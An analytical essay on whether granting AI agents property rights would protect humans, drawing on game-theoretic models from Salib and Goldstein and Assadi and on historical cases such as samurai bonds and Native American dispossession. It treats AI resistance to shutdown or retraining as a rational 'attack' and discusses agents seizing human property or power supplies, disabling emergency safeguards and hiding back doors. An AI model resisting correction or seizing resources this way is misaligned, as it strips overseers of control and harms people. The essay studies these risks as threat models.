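*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) treats people and AI agents as two players in a game. It starts from current law, under which an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The system has a reason to resist, because it cannot achieve its goals once it is gone. The police would take the company's side. Each player can either attack, by trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Shutting an AI down or retraining it counts as an attack.

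| | AI agents attack | AI agents ignore people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI agents 0 |
| People ignore AI agents | People 0, AI agents 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters. If its opponent holds back, a player gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. If its opponent attacks, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. This prisoner's dilemma depends on the assumption that striking first is a big advantage. Salib and Goldstein say that other assumptions would produce milder games, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

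Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. Promising not to delete it helps only sometimes. Suppose people keep making the AI work for them but treat it better, so that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI prefers this to fighting for 1,000, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such deal is possible, because the AI would have to get more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000, with only 3,999 to divide. The AI may also doubt the promise, since people would gain by breaking it.

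### From one fight to many trades

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI agents make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach there might be no court left to sue in. But a court can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In their example, a buyer and a seller who both keep their word each get a payoff of 3. Without a court, someone who cheats an honest partner gets 5 and the partner gets nothing, so nobody trades and each side gets 1. If a court makes cheats pay damages, a cheat gets only 2, so both sides do better by keeping the bargain.

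Each player gains only 3 from a trade, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack, but players can trade repeatedly and attack only once. After 1,667 trades, each has earned more than 5,000. The agents need property rights to keep what they earn, and the right to sue so that nobody can avoid paying them by threatening to destroy them.

This calculation counts a trade in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein's claim that dropping this simplification would generally just mean more trades were needed holds only for very patient traders. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is the better choice. Peace is better only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per trade. That is easy for parties that trade every day, who need only discount the future by less than about 20 per cent a year, but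 nearly impossible for parties that trade once a year. The patience that lets AI agents out-save people would therefore also give them more reason to keep the peace.

Trust matters even when trade is worth more than victory, because the best reply to an attack is to attack. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Suppose each side gets 6,000 in total if both trade. A side that trades gets nothing if the other attacks, while a side that attacks gets 5,000 if the other trades and 1,000 if the other attacks too. Trade is then the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to trade. If mutual trade is worth 5,100 to each side, that threshold rises to about 91 per cent, and if it is worth 15,000, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent. Salib and Goldstein think law can supply some of this trust. When people grant rights to AI systems they could still dominate, they give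 up something valuable, which is good evidence that they mean to trade. For this reason, among others, Salib and Goldstein would grant rights before AI agents become dangerous.

### Who is protected by trade

All this assumes that AI agents will want something people sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI agents might, even after they surpass people at every task, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in billings, so she is better off paying a slower accountant $300. An AI agent short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its data centre and use the chips for something more valuable than controlling maintenance robots.

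The argument fails if people use up a resource the agent is short of. People can live without advanced chips, but they need energy. If energy is scarce, an agent that does maintenance more efficiently than a human worker has no incentive to spend energy on keeping that worker alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that the agent would then have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

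Property owners are in a weaker position than workers, because an AI agent that killed a landlord would still have the land, whereas killing a worker would end the work. Salib and Goldstein treat trade in resources as a reason for peace only until the resources have changed hands. An owner could keep the trade going by leasing land instead of selling it, but a tenant strong enough to take the land could use it the same way without paying rent.

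Peace also does not guarantee that people keep their existing share. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that each side has an even chance of winning and that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any settlement that gave them more than that. But if AI agents had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, they could expect about 98 per cent from fighting, and people about 1 per cent. A settlement would still be possible, but people would have to hand over nearly all their property.

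People could improve their bargaining position by making war more harmful to AI agents. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, since this might hurt AI agents far more than people. This would work only if the agents could not quietly disable the system first.

### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi drops the assumption that people have anything to sell. He asks why the rest of the United States doesn't expropriate Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and would easily win a war. Goodwill is part of the reason they don't, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that everyone else would wonder whether they were next. People who expect to lose a business stop investing in it, so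 even those who kept their property would find less to buy. He cites Russia's economic collapse after the Bolsheviks nationalised industry.

Assadi calls secure property a focal point, an arrangement that many parties keep to because each expects the others to keep to it. He argues that if AI agents own property under the same law as people, they will hesitate to take human property, because doing so would make all property less safe. The agents only have to value a working property system more than whatever people own, even if they don't like people or want their labour.

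Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi on AXRP, doubted that taking property from people who produce nothing would frighten agents that produce a lot. Assadi asked him to imagine three grades of AI agent, from A, the least capable, to C, the most capable. The A agents are useful now, but newer models will eventually make them obsolete, and they will then live on their savings, as people do. They would be foolish to support a rule that allows property to be taken from those who produce nothing. The C agents may never become obsolete, but they employ A agents, who might strike or demand higher wages if they felt threatened.

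Filan replied that the C agents could destroy the A agents and run copies of themselves on the vacant computers, an option human conquerors never had. Assadi answered that computers are easy to wreck, so the A agents could leave nothing worth stealing. Assadi added that small, cheap models may always be needed for simple jobs. Filan suspected that owners would make valuable computers much harder to break, and they did not settle the question.

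The reply about obsolete agents works only if older agents lose their usefulness but keep their savings, their wish to go on existing and some power to resist. If developers can upgrade old agents indefinitely, or if old agents are content to be replaced, no agents are in the position of the A agents, and people lose their most natural allies.

### Respect for the first holder

The biologist John Maynard Smith used the hawk-dove game to show how respect for possession could arise among animals without laws. In the game, two animals want the same territory. A Hawk always fights for it, while a Dove retreats from a Hawk and shares with another Dove. A third type, which Maynard Smith called Bourgeois, fights if it was there first and retreats otherwise.

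Suppose the territory is worth 10, the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth −30, and each animal is the first holder half the time. Two Bourgeois animals never fight, because only one of them can have been there first, and each gets 5 on average. A Hawk among Bourgeois animals gets 10 without a fight when it is the first holder. When it is not, it fights and has an even chance of winning 10 or losing 30, an average of −10. Its overall average is zero. A Dove among them averages 2.5. Respecting the first holder therefore beats always fighting, as long as the harm from an injury exceeds the value of the territory.

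However, these animals are equally strong. With the same numbers, a challenger that wins more than three-quarters of its fights gains by attacking the holder, and an AI agent much stronger than people would win that often. The model also allows the opposite custom, in which the holder always gives way to the challenger. Once everyone follows either custom, nobody gains by breaking it, so the game cannot be used to predict which custom AI agents would adopt.

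People who would lose a fight therefore have to rely on others to make seizing their property less worthwhile. Assadi argues that other AI agents would do this by stopping investment, striking or arming themselves after they see the seizure.

### How large a stake is too tempting?

How much protection this gives depends on the size of the human stake. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. AI agents can take all human property without a fight, and they divide it in proportion to what they already own. If confidence in property law then collapses, they lose half of what they owned before but keep what they took. With h as the human share of wealth, written as a decimal, seizure pays if:

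chance of collapse < h ÷ (0.5 × (1 − h))

| Human share | Gain to AI agents, out of 100 | Their loss if property law collapses | Seizure pays if the chance of collapse is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 49.5 | below about 2% |
| 10% | 10 | 45 | below about 22% |
| 20% | 20 | 40 | below 50% |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | anything, even 100% |

If people hold 1 per cent, the agents should leave it alone unless they are almost sure that the law will survive the theft. If people hold more than one-third, the agents should take it even if they are certain that the law will collapse. That threshold would rise to one-half if the collapse wiped out everything the agents had owned before.

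The larger the share of wealth humans hold, the more AI agents gain by seizing it and the less they have of their own to lose. This is a problem for people who want to keep their share, because they start with nearly everything. If they begin with 99 per cent and the agents' wealth grows 5 per cent a year faster than theirs, their share takes about 106 years to fall to a third. If the agents became strong enough to seize property before then, the fear of losing half their own wealth would not stop them. Until then, people would need some other protection, such as aligned AI or control over the computers that the agents run on.

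The illustration also treats AI agents as one group, but an agent that acts alone has different incentives. Suppose it owns 0.1 per cent of the world's wealth and could take the human 1 per cent for itself. It would gain ten times its current wealth and risk losing half of that wealth, so it would go ahead even if it expected the law to collapse. Other agents would bear most of the damage from a collapse, which gives them a reason to stop the theft.

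Filan raised the possibility that each AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of trying to expropriate someone. With 200 agents acting independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 63 per cent. Assadi agreed that one seizure could start a chain reaction, since there would be less trust left to preserve. He hoped that AI agents would police each other to prevent it. Owners would have to rely on this policing, because few other things would restrain a single reckless agent.

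Owners can encourage this policing by holding the same assets as AI agents. If people own 60 per cent of a company's shares and AI agents own the rest, nobody can cancel the human shares without tampering with a register that the agents also rely on. A special class of assets that only people hold would be easier to take without alarming other owners. Shared ownership may affect attitudes as well as incentives. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Nobody knows whether AI agents would respond the same way, but the possibility is another argument for holding the market portfolio, which costs the owner nothing extra.

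### When fear of precedent might fail

Assadi concedes that a single dominant AI would have no need to preserve anyone's confidence in property, because no other agent would matter to it, but he argues that such an AI is unlikely. It is usually expected to arise through a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster. Whether this happens depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

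Assadi thinks there may be about a 50 per cent chance that r exceeded 1 in recent years. But researchers had growing supplies of chips and data in those years, and the supply of chips could not keep up with an explosion. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent. He also expects AI abilities to be uneven, so AI agents and people would work together for a long time and the agents would build their wealth inside the human property system. He gave these figures at the start of 2026 and called the underlying estimates extremely noisy. Even if he is right, a risk of 5 to 10 per cent is large for someone with a stake to protect, and no choice of investments reduces it.

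AI agents might also cooperate so well that they don't need property rules to avoid fighting each other. They could take everything people own, agree to stop there, and trust each other to keep the agreement. Assadi replies that being more rational does not remove the two main obstacles to agreement. Parties often cannot reveal what they know without giving up an advantage, and they cannot bind their future selves. Agents could show each other their code, but agents built from neural networks cannot interpret even their own networks. They could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

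He adds that unsophisticated parties usually keep their property in today's economy. Amazon doesn't rob a man who sells ice cream on the beach, even though he may understand nothing about Amazon's corporate structure. Filan thought advanced AI might see people as more like pigs, which would rather not be killed but can't do much about it. Assadi answered that, unlike animals, people can observe a rule against killing and understand an offer to trade.

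Assadi makes a good case that the agents will not coordinate perfectly, but they may not need to. In the illustration, if people hold 10 per cent, the agents need only get the chance of collapse below about 22 per cent. The ice-cream seller is also safer than the comparison suggests, because human police and courts protect him and Amazon would gain little more than a cart by robbing him. Someone who held a tenth of the world's wealth, with no police force able to stop the buyer, would be much less safe.

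Agents could instead adopt a rule that protects only AI property. Every agent would know that the rule protected it, so none would need to fear for its own property when people were expropriated. Assadi replies that most natural dividing lines between groups never lead to war, and that alliances might include both people and AI agents. He thinks denying AI agents rights is the surest way to make this dividing line matter, since slave revolts have sometimes ended in massacres of free people. He also warns that someone who accepts one exception cannot be sure where the exceptions will end, and gives the example of Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who supported Hitler until the regime turned on Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation.

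I think this is the most serious objection, because the line between people and machines is unusually clear. Weaker agents might still doubt that the stronger ones would stop at that line, but the stronger ones would have good reason to reassure them. Joint ownership would make the line harder to apply, as would digital copies of human minds, if anyone ever makes them.

Finally, seizing property sets a precedent only if others learn of it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes that if someone conquered an occupied galaxy, nearby galaxies might take millions of years to find out. On Earth, an AI manager that secretly drained its clients' accounts would likewise not alarm other owners until somebody noticed.

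### Does title rest on force?

*On Owning Galaxies* rejects the idea that shares in OpenAI will one day buy moons and galaxies, a view it attributes to Dwarkesh Patel, the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner and others. It blames the idea on a failure to imagine how much superintelligence would change. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks why anyone would respect private property forever and on any scale, when it is not obvious that they will respect it on Earth under normal conditions. He points out that Trammell and Patel assume secure property in an essay that calls for heavy taxes on wealth, which he regards as the nice way of not respecting property. Other critics include the technology analyst Ben Thompson and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes.

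Critics correctly object that models of AI wealth assume the law they depend on. The rule about the growth gap, for example, describes how shares change if nobody steals, so it cannot be evidence that nobody will. Salib and Goldstein openly make a similar assumption. They first suppose that law constrains both sides, then drop that assumption, which leaves the stag hunt. There, law can help the two sides trust each other, but it cannot make them trade if trade isn't worth more than war.

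A property title is only as good as the force behind it, but that force also depends on cooperation. A sheriff can evict a squatter only if deputies follow orders, judges back them up and the neighbours don't resist, and each of them goes along partly because they expect the others to. A focal point can therefore explain why armed people usually side with the legal owner. If AI agents did the policing, a human owner's title would depend on what those agents expected of each other, and the expectations of deputies and neighbours would hardly matter.

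In *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein describe an economy without property rights, in which anyone can take goods from anyone weaker. The strongest agent takes what it likes best, the next strongest chooses from what remains, and so on. The outcome is stable and can be efficient, meaning nobody could gain without somebody else losing. So order and efficiency alone don't require the strong to respect the property of the weak.

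In the jungle model, the weak get whatever the strong cannot use. Suppose there are 100 acres, the strongest agent can use 50, the next can use 30, and a human comes last. The human gets 20 acres. If the strongest agent can use all 100, the human gets nothing, and the same would happen with an AI agent whose appetite was unlimited. But the model assumes that the stock of goods is fixed, that nothing is produced, and that the strong lose nothing by taking goods. It therefore leaves out the loss of investment that Assadi thinks would deter a thief. Whether the jungle model or Assadi's fits better depends on how much of the AI agents' wealth would survive without trust, which nobody has measured.

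Some defenders of property expect developers to train AI systems to obey the law, and expect the rich people and officials in charge to keep rules that suit them, so their argument doesn't rely on trade or precedent. This could work as long as those people stay in control. But ordinary shareholders have no direct say in what developers tell an AI to do. A small group that did have a say could decide to divide everything equally among its own members, which is at least as natural a focal point as dividing it by share ownership.

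### What it costs to give AI agents property

AI agents might respect human property for fear of setting a precedent that threatens their own, but this fear can restrain them only if they have property to lose. As of late 2026, they cannot legally own any. Letting them keep their wages would give them something to lose, but this value leakage would also turn them into savers who compete with humans and shrink the human share.

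Assadi told Filan that AI agents will probably control most property whatever people do, because they will earn higher wages and invest them. But wages enrich an agent only if the law lets it keep them. The effect on human wealth also depends on how the law is written. Assadi suggests that an AI's maker could receive part of the AI's earnings, as a shareholder would, or could train the AI to hand over most of its wages willingly. Without such an arrangement, few companies would pay to build AI systems, and Filan once asked Salib whether AI rights were secretly a proposal to pause AI.

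Filan objected that a developer who can make an AI willing to give its money away can probably also make it do other things people want, which would leave little need for AI property. Assadi agreed that permanent alignment would remove most of that need. But he expects the values of AI systems to drift over many generations, so that property rights gradually replace alignment as what keeps people safe.

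Salib and Goldstein think rights would also make AI agents easier to govern, since an agent with money can pay a fine. They would make an agent's rights conditional on duties, such as not improving its own abilities without human oversight and not buying weapons or political influence. They would not give agents a right to copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They accept that the plan could backfire if an agent traded peacefully until it no longer needed people and then attacked from a much stronger position. They still expect rights to reduce the danger on balance, because in their model the alternative is immediate conflict. Someone who thinks people could control AI agents for decades has less reason to take the risk.

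Assadi guesses that the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement is roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AI agents get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. The middle of his range is 7.5 per cent with rights and 15 per cent without. If AI agents have no rights and people own everything as long as they avoid disaster, people's expected share is 85 per cent. To do as well with rights, they would have to keep about 92 per cent of all wealth. If they started with 99 per cent and the growth gap was 5 per cent a year, they would fall below that after about 43 years. Someone who cares only about the human share might therefore refuse to grant the rights, but someone who mainly wants to stay alive and live comfortably should accept a much smaller share to halve the risk of disaster.

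## What history shows about owners who lost power

Many groups have gone on owning property after they stopped being useful or lost the strength to defend it. Their histories are the closest thing we have to evidence of how invested owners might fare among more capable AI agents, although every new ruler so far has been human. The cases in the table are not a random sample, so they are a better guide to how owners lose property than to how often they lose it.

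| Owners | What changed | What they kept | Main causes of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| British landed families | Cheap imported grain from the 1870s | Perhaps 30% of England's land after 140 years, but a much smaller share of national wealth | Market, then tax |
| Japan's samurai | A conscript army replaced them in 1873 | About 37% of their income as a class by the late 1870s | Law |
| Investors in Russia and China | Communist revolutions in 1917 and 1949 | Almost nothing inside the country | Force, then law |
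| Native American nations | Settlers came to outnumber them | Between 1% and 6% of their land | Treaty, law and force |
| Indian princes | British supremacy, then independence in 1947 | Most of their territory for 90 years, then state pensions for about 20 | Law |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | British settlement from 1803 | Almost no land by 1835 | Force |
| Pensioners today | Retirement from paid work | Usually everything, except in financial crises | Inflation and law |

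### Landed families in Britain

In 1873, about 4,200 people owned more than half of England and Wales, and landowners still dominated both houses of Parliament. Then railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Europe. The price of British wheat fell by 60 per cent between 1877 and 1894, and farm rents fell by about 25 per cent.

Taxes took more. In 1894 Parliament introduced a duty on estates at death with a top rate of 8 per cent, which it raised to 40 per cent in 1919 and 80 per cent in 1949. If an estate passes to an heir every thirty years, those rates cost as much as yearly wealth taxes of about 0.3, 1.7 and 5.4 per cent.

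Some families avoided most inheritance tax by holding their property in trusts. The Grosvenors, dukes of Westminster, own the part of London that became Mayfair and Belgravia. When the sixth duke died in 2016, trusts held most of the family's fortune of about £9 billion. Such trusts generally pay up to 6 per cent every ten years instead of 40 per cent at each death.

The campaigner Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still own about 30 per cent of England. Their share of the land has roughly halved, but farming's share of Britain's national income has fallen much further, from about a seventh in the early 1870s to less than 1 per cent now.

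Millidge regards the decline of Europe's aristocrats as a warning. They had the land, the political power and the money to build factories, yet within two centuries they were minor players. Critics often reply that the aristocrats' heirs are still very rich on average. Many British peers are, but counting only today's titled families leaves out those who lost their estates. Europe had perhaps 3 or 4 million nobles in the eighteenth century, and few of their descendants live off an estate. The critics are also talking about how wealthy the heirs are, while Millidge is describing their loss of share. He agrees that a minor rich person today probably lives better than a powerful lord once did.

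Owners of a declining industry can still do better than average. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) reports that railways fell from 63 per cent of the American stock market's value in 1900 to less than 1 per cent today, yet railway shares outperformed the market. That return assumes that the owner reinvested every dividend. A landowner could also have stayed rich by putting his rents into company shares, but not if he spent them on a large house and a stable.

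### Six centuries of Florentine surnames

To measure how long a family's advantage lasts, Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, matched surnames in a Florentine tax survey of 1427 with the city's tax records for 2011. In 2011, people whose surnames were at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned about 5 per cent more than people whose surnames were at the 10th percentile. The same comparison for property wealth gives a difference of 12 per cent.

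By one estimate, earnings 1 per cent higher among a surname's bearers in 1427 are associated with earnings 0.04 per cent higher among its bearers today. About twenty generations separate the two dates, so this implies that each generation kept about 85 per cent of its parents' proportional advantage. If each had kept half, less than a millionth of the original advantage would remain.

Sharing a surname doesn't prove descent, and the study covers only names that still occur in Florence. When Barone and Mocetti gave more weight to rare names, for which the family link is more reliable, the results were, if anything, slightly stronger. They also found that people are more likely to be lawyers, bankers, doctors or goldsmiths if people with their surname had the same profession in 1427. Families may therefore have passed on some of the advantage through professions and connections, which would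 be little use to people who live entirely on their assets. In any case, families that had kept their fortunes would have far more than a 12 per cent lead over the descendants of the poor.

### Samurai paid off in bonds

The samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, made up about 5 per cent of the population and lived on yearly stipends. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, a new central government took over these payments, which accounted for a quarter to a third of its spending in the 1870s. In 1873 it created a conscript army and no longer needed the samurai as soldiers. Three years later it forced them to exchange their stipends for government bonds.

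*The Samurai Bond* (Basco and Tang, 2023) gives the official scale for converting samurai stipends into bonds. Samurai with the smallest stipends received bonds worth fourteen years' income at 7 per cent interest, and those with the largest received bonds worth five years' income at 5 per cent.

| Yearly stipend (yen) | Value of bonds (yen) | Yearly interest (yen) | Income kept |
|---|---|---|---|
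| 20 | 280 | 19.60 | 98% |
| 120 | 1,320 | 79.20 | 66% |
| 1,500 | 11,250 | 562.50 | 37.5% |
| 80,000 | 400,000 | 20,000 | 25% |

The poorest samurai seem to have lost almost nothing in the conversion, but many of their stipends had already been cut. According to Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished*, the new government had reduced stipends nearly to subsistence level before 1869 in the domains it defeated. Yearly payments to the whole class fell from 34.6 million yen before 1868 to 12.8 million after the conversion.

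From December 1873, samurai with small stipends could exchange them for six years' income, half in cash and half in 8 per cent bonds. Nearly 95,000 did so over the next three years. The poorest of those who waited got fourteen years' income. Owners who expect to lose a privilege may be tempted to accept the first offer, which can be worse than a later one.

The bonds also exposed their owners to inflation. Samurai had received their stipends in rice, but the bonds paid a fixed number of yen, and the price of rice roughly doubled between 1877 and 1880. A poor samurai who still received 98 per cent of his old income in yen could then buy only about half as much rice. The government kept its promise to repay, redeeming the 7 per cent bonds by 1891 and the 5 per cent bonds by 1906, but anyone who spent the repayment had nothing left.

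Many samurai tried to invest. The number of national banks, which could accept the bonds as capital, rose from 6 to 153 in three years, and by 1879 samurai and nobles had supplied 76 per cent of the banks' capital. But only 27 per cent of the bonds by value went into these banks. Historians disagree about how good the samurai were at business. Ishikawa had received more in bonds per inhabitant than any prefecture except Tokyo, but in 1882 an inspector from Tokyo reported that few former samurai there had succeeded with the loans they received to start enterprises, and that many faced hunger and cold. The inspector blamed laziness, but as a government official he had an obvious reason not to blame the policy.

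The conversion set off riots, and a samurai rebellion failed in 1877. *Making reform and stability compatible with each other* argues that Japan's leaders had weakened the opposition by finding positions for the members of the old elite most able to lead a reaction, those with financial or administrative skills. Former samurai without such skills had much less bargaining power.

### Shareholders in Russia and China

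After 1917 the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian companies and cancelled the state's debts. The Chinese Communists took Shanghai in May 1949, and its stock exchange did not reopen until 1990. Białkowski and Ronn argue in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse* (2014) that shareholders in both countries lost everything.

Some investors with assets abroad probably did better. Bryan Taylor, chief economist at the data company Finaeon, compares Shanghai and Hong Kong to regional exchanges within one country, which implies that the closure of the Shanghai exchange did not wipe out every investor in Chinese companies. Foreigners who held Russian and Chinese bonds received some compensation in the 1980s and 1990s, but after such a long wait they had still lost about 99 per cent.

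Estimates of investment returns can miss owners' losses because people tend to study markets that survived. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices for 39 markets. Between 1921 and 1996, American shares rose by 4.3 per cent a year after inflation, while the median for other countries was 0.8 per cent. Excluding dividends, 100 invested at those rates for 75 years grows to about 2,350 in America and about 180 in the median market. Someone who plans for the next century using only American figures is assuming their own country will be as lucky.

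An earlier version of the study, reported in NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), compared several world indexes. An index that counted each market only since its last interruption rose by 5.35 per cent a year. The figure fell to 4.74 per cent when the index included failed markets, on the assumption that investors in them lost half their money. Over 75 years, leaving out the failures makes final wealth look about 50 per cent larger.

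The assumed loss of 50 per cent may be too small. The published study raised it to 75 per cent, and Białkowski and Ronn would raise it to 100. They also object to treating shares in Nazi Germany or occupied France as if trading had only paused. A Jewish owner whose shares the state had taken did not benefit when the market recovered after the war. They call their own figure an upper bound, since many other owners kept their shares.

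Share prices were only a weak warning that a market would disappear. Markets that later disappeared fell by 27 per cent in the year before they closed, while those that later recovered fell by 16 per cent. Dimson and colleagues found no relationship between an index of geopolitical threats and world share returns over the following month or year. An owner who plans to move their money just before a seizure is unlikely to know when one is coming.

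### Conquered peoples

Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples in North America*, compared the past and present lands of Native nations in what is now the contiguous United States. The total area had shrunk by 98.9 per cent, or by 93.9 per cent if land used by several nations is counted only once. About 42 per cent of the nations had no officially recognised land left. Allotment explains only the last part of this loss. When it began in 1887, Native Americans still held roughly 7 per cent of the country outside Alaska, having already lost the rest through treaties, forced removal and war.

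Assadi thinks people exaggerate how much conquerors usually take. He points out that neither the Mongols nor the conquistadors seized everything, and that some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. He expects the worst seizures where the gap in sophistication is very large and the two sides share no legal system. He therefore thinks AI agents would be more dangerous if they suddenly appeared as a powerful, separate society than if they gradually joined human organisations.

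Assadi also doubts that taking all Native land was rational. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native nations to adopt modern farming, after which they would need less land and could give up most of it without being harmed. Andrew Jackson's government abandoned this policy in the 1830s and expelled the Cherokee and others. Assadi blames this on racism and a lack of police to keep settlers out. He argues that the broken treaties made other nations less willing to negotiate and later wars more costly.

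Presidents Jefferson and Jackson wanted the same Native land, though Jackson's policy was more brutal. In an 1803 letter to the governor of Indiana Territory, Jefferson wrote that he would be glad to see influential Native people fall into debt, because they would then give up land to pay their debts.

The Cherokee also had much of the integration that is supposed to protect weaker owners, including commercial farms, a written constitution and a newspaper. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their territory. Neither Georgia nor President Jackson complied. In 1838 soldiers began to force about 16,000 Cherokee west, and perhaps 4,000 of them died.

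White landowners had little reason to fear that the government would take their land next. In 1823 the Supreme Court had held that Native nations had only a right to occupy their land and could give up that right only to the government, so settlers could see that the seizures would stop at Native land. Investment in the United States continued to grow. This is strong evidence against relying on AI agents to fear that taking people's property would set a precedent for taking their own, because the line between people and machines would be at least as easy to see. It also weakens Białkowski and Ronn's argument that property rights are indivisible. A government that takes one group's property can later take another's, but it may not do so for a very long time.

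India fits Assadi's argument better. Britain annexed several princely states in the 1840s and 1850s, but largely stopped after the rebellion of 1857, in which many princes had stayed loyal. In 1947 princes still ruled about two-fifths of the country. But the British left them in place partly because they governed their territories cheaply and supplied troops, so their survival is weak evidence about what happens to owners with nothing to offer.

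After independence, India persuaded its princes to give up their states in return for yearly payments called privy purses, which the constitution of 1950 guaranteed. In 1971 Parliament amended the constitution and abolished the payments. The princes could not take their states back, but they kept a good deal of ordinary private property, including palaces that some families turned into hotels.

Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case of a total seizure that benefited the people who carried it out. Several thousand Aboriginal people probably lived there when British settlement began in 1803. After a war in the 1820s and early 1830s, the colonial government moved most of the roughly 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where many died of disease. Assadi says that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with, and that they gradually died out.

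Both claims are open to challenge. In 1846, people on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had not been prisoners but had given up their country under an agreement with the governor. If they were right, the British negotiated an agreement and then broke it once the other side could no longer fight. Many of today's Tasmanians have Aboriginal ancestors, including women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands.

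### Why pensioners keep their savings

Pensioners do little paid work and could not overpower younger people, yet they own a great deal. In the United States, people aged 70 and over hold roughly 30 per cent of household wealth. Few politicians propose taking it, and there are several possible reasons.

About three-quarters of American citizens over 65 voted in the 2020 presidential election, compared with about half of those under 25. Older people also have relatives, who hope to inherit from them and might have to support them if they became poor. And nearly everyone expects to grow old, so a worker who supports taking pensioners' savings is putting their own at risk.

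The American federal government spends several times as much per head on older people as on children, which suggests that affection isn't enough to secure a share of resources. Both groups have relatives who care about them, but children can't vote, and adults expect to grow old but not to be children again. Either or both of these differences could explain the gap in spending, and the comparison doesn't show which matters more.

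Even together, these protections have limits. In 2008 Argentina's government took over about $30 billion of private pension savings. Hungary took most of its private pension funds in 2010 and 2011, and Poland took about half of its funds' assets in 2014. All three countries were democracies where many people expected to retire. The governments replaced the savings with promises of state pensions, so savers lost their assets but not all of their future income. Pensioners' political strength seems to protect their standard of living better than it protects their ownership of particular property.

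AI agents will not have human grandparents or grow old as humans do. At most, they may expect newer models to make them obsolete. Without secure property rights, people would have to rely on votes, which protect them only while elected governments control whoever enforces the law.

### An annual risk of losing everything

National stock market records allow a rough estimate of the risk that investors lose everything. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2025* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2025) has 28 series that begin in 1900. Five combine several countries, and the other 23 each cover one country for 125 years, which gives 2,875 country-years. Russia and China had no stock market for about 115 of these country-years, so investors had something to lose in about 2,760. Two total losses give a risk of 0.07 per cent a year. With so few events, the true figure could be anywhere between about 0.01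 and 0.26 per cent.

A broader count gives a higher rate of loss. The trade publication Investment Officer includes Russia in 2022 as another total loss, although it mainly affected foreign investors. Białkowski and Ronn's approach would add Germany, Austria and France under Nazi rule. The list also omits countries such as Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Cuba, where Communist governments nationalised most businesses. Adding those six brings the total to twelve losses in about 3,160 country-years, or 0.38 per cent a year. This somewhat overstates the risk, because owners lost in every country added. A cautious owner might still round the rate up to 0.5 per cent.

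| Yearly risk of total loss | Chance of keeping the stake for 30 years | For 100 years | For 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 98% | 93% | 81% |
| 0.25% | 93% | 78% | 47% |
| 0.5% | 86% | 61% | 22% |
| 1.5% | 64% | 22% | 1% |

The last row is close to the Native American experience. Losing 98.9 per cent over three centuries is equivalent to losing 1.5 per cent of what remains every year.

On average, a 0.5 per cent yearly risk of seizure reduces an owner's share as fast as spending another 0.5 per cent of their wealth a year. But an owner who spends too much gets poorer gradually and can cut back. With this risk of seizure, about 61 owners in 100 keep everything for a century and the other 39 lose everything.

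Owners can reduce that danger by spreading their property across countries. Someone who keeps a tenth of their wealth in each of ten countries, each with an independent 0.5 per cent risk of loss a year, still expects to lose 39 per cent over a century, but their chance of losing all of it is about 1 in 11,000. Spreading property would help much less against AI agents, which could become stronger than the police in every country at about the same time.

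The yearly risk is also unlikely to be constant. The Cherokee were in far more danger in the 1830s than fifty years later, when they had much less left to take. Suppose the arrival of powerful AI brings twenty years with a 3 per cent yearly risk, followed by eighty with a 0.07 per cent yearly risk. The chance of keeping a stake for the whole century is then about 51 per cent, and nearly all the danger comes in the first twenty years. An owner who still had a stake after that period could reasonably be optimistic about the rest.

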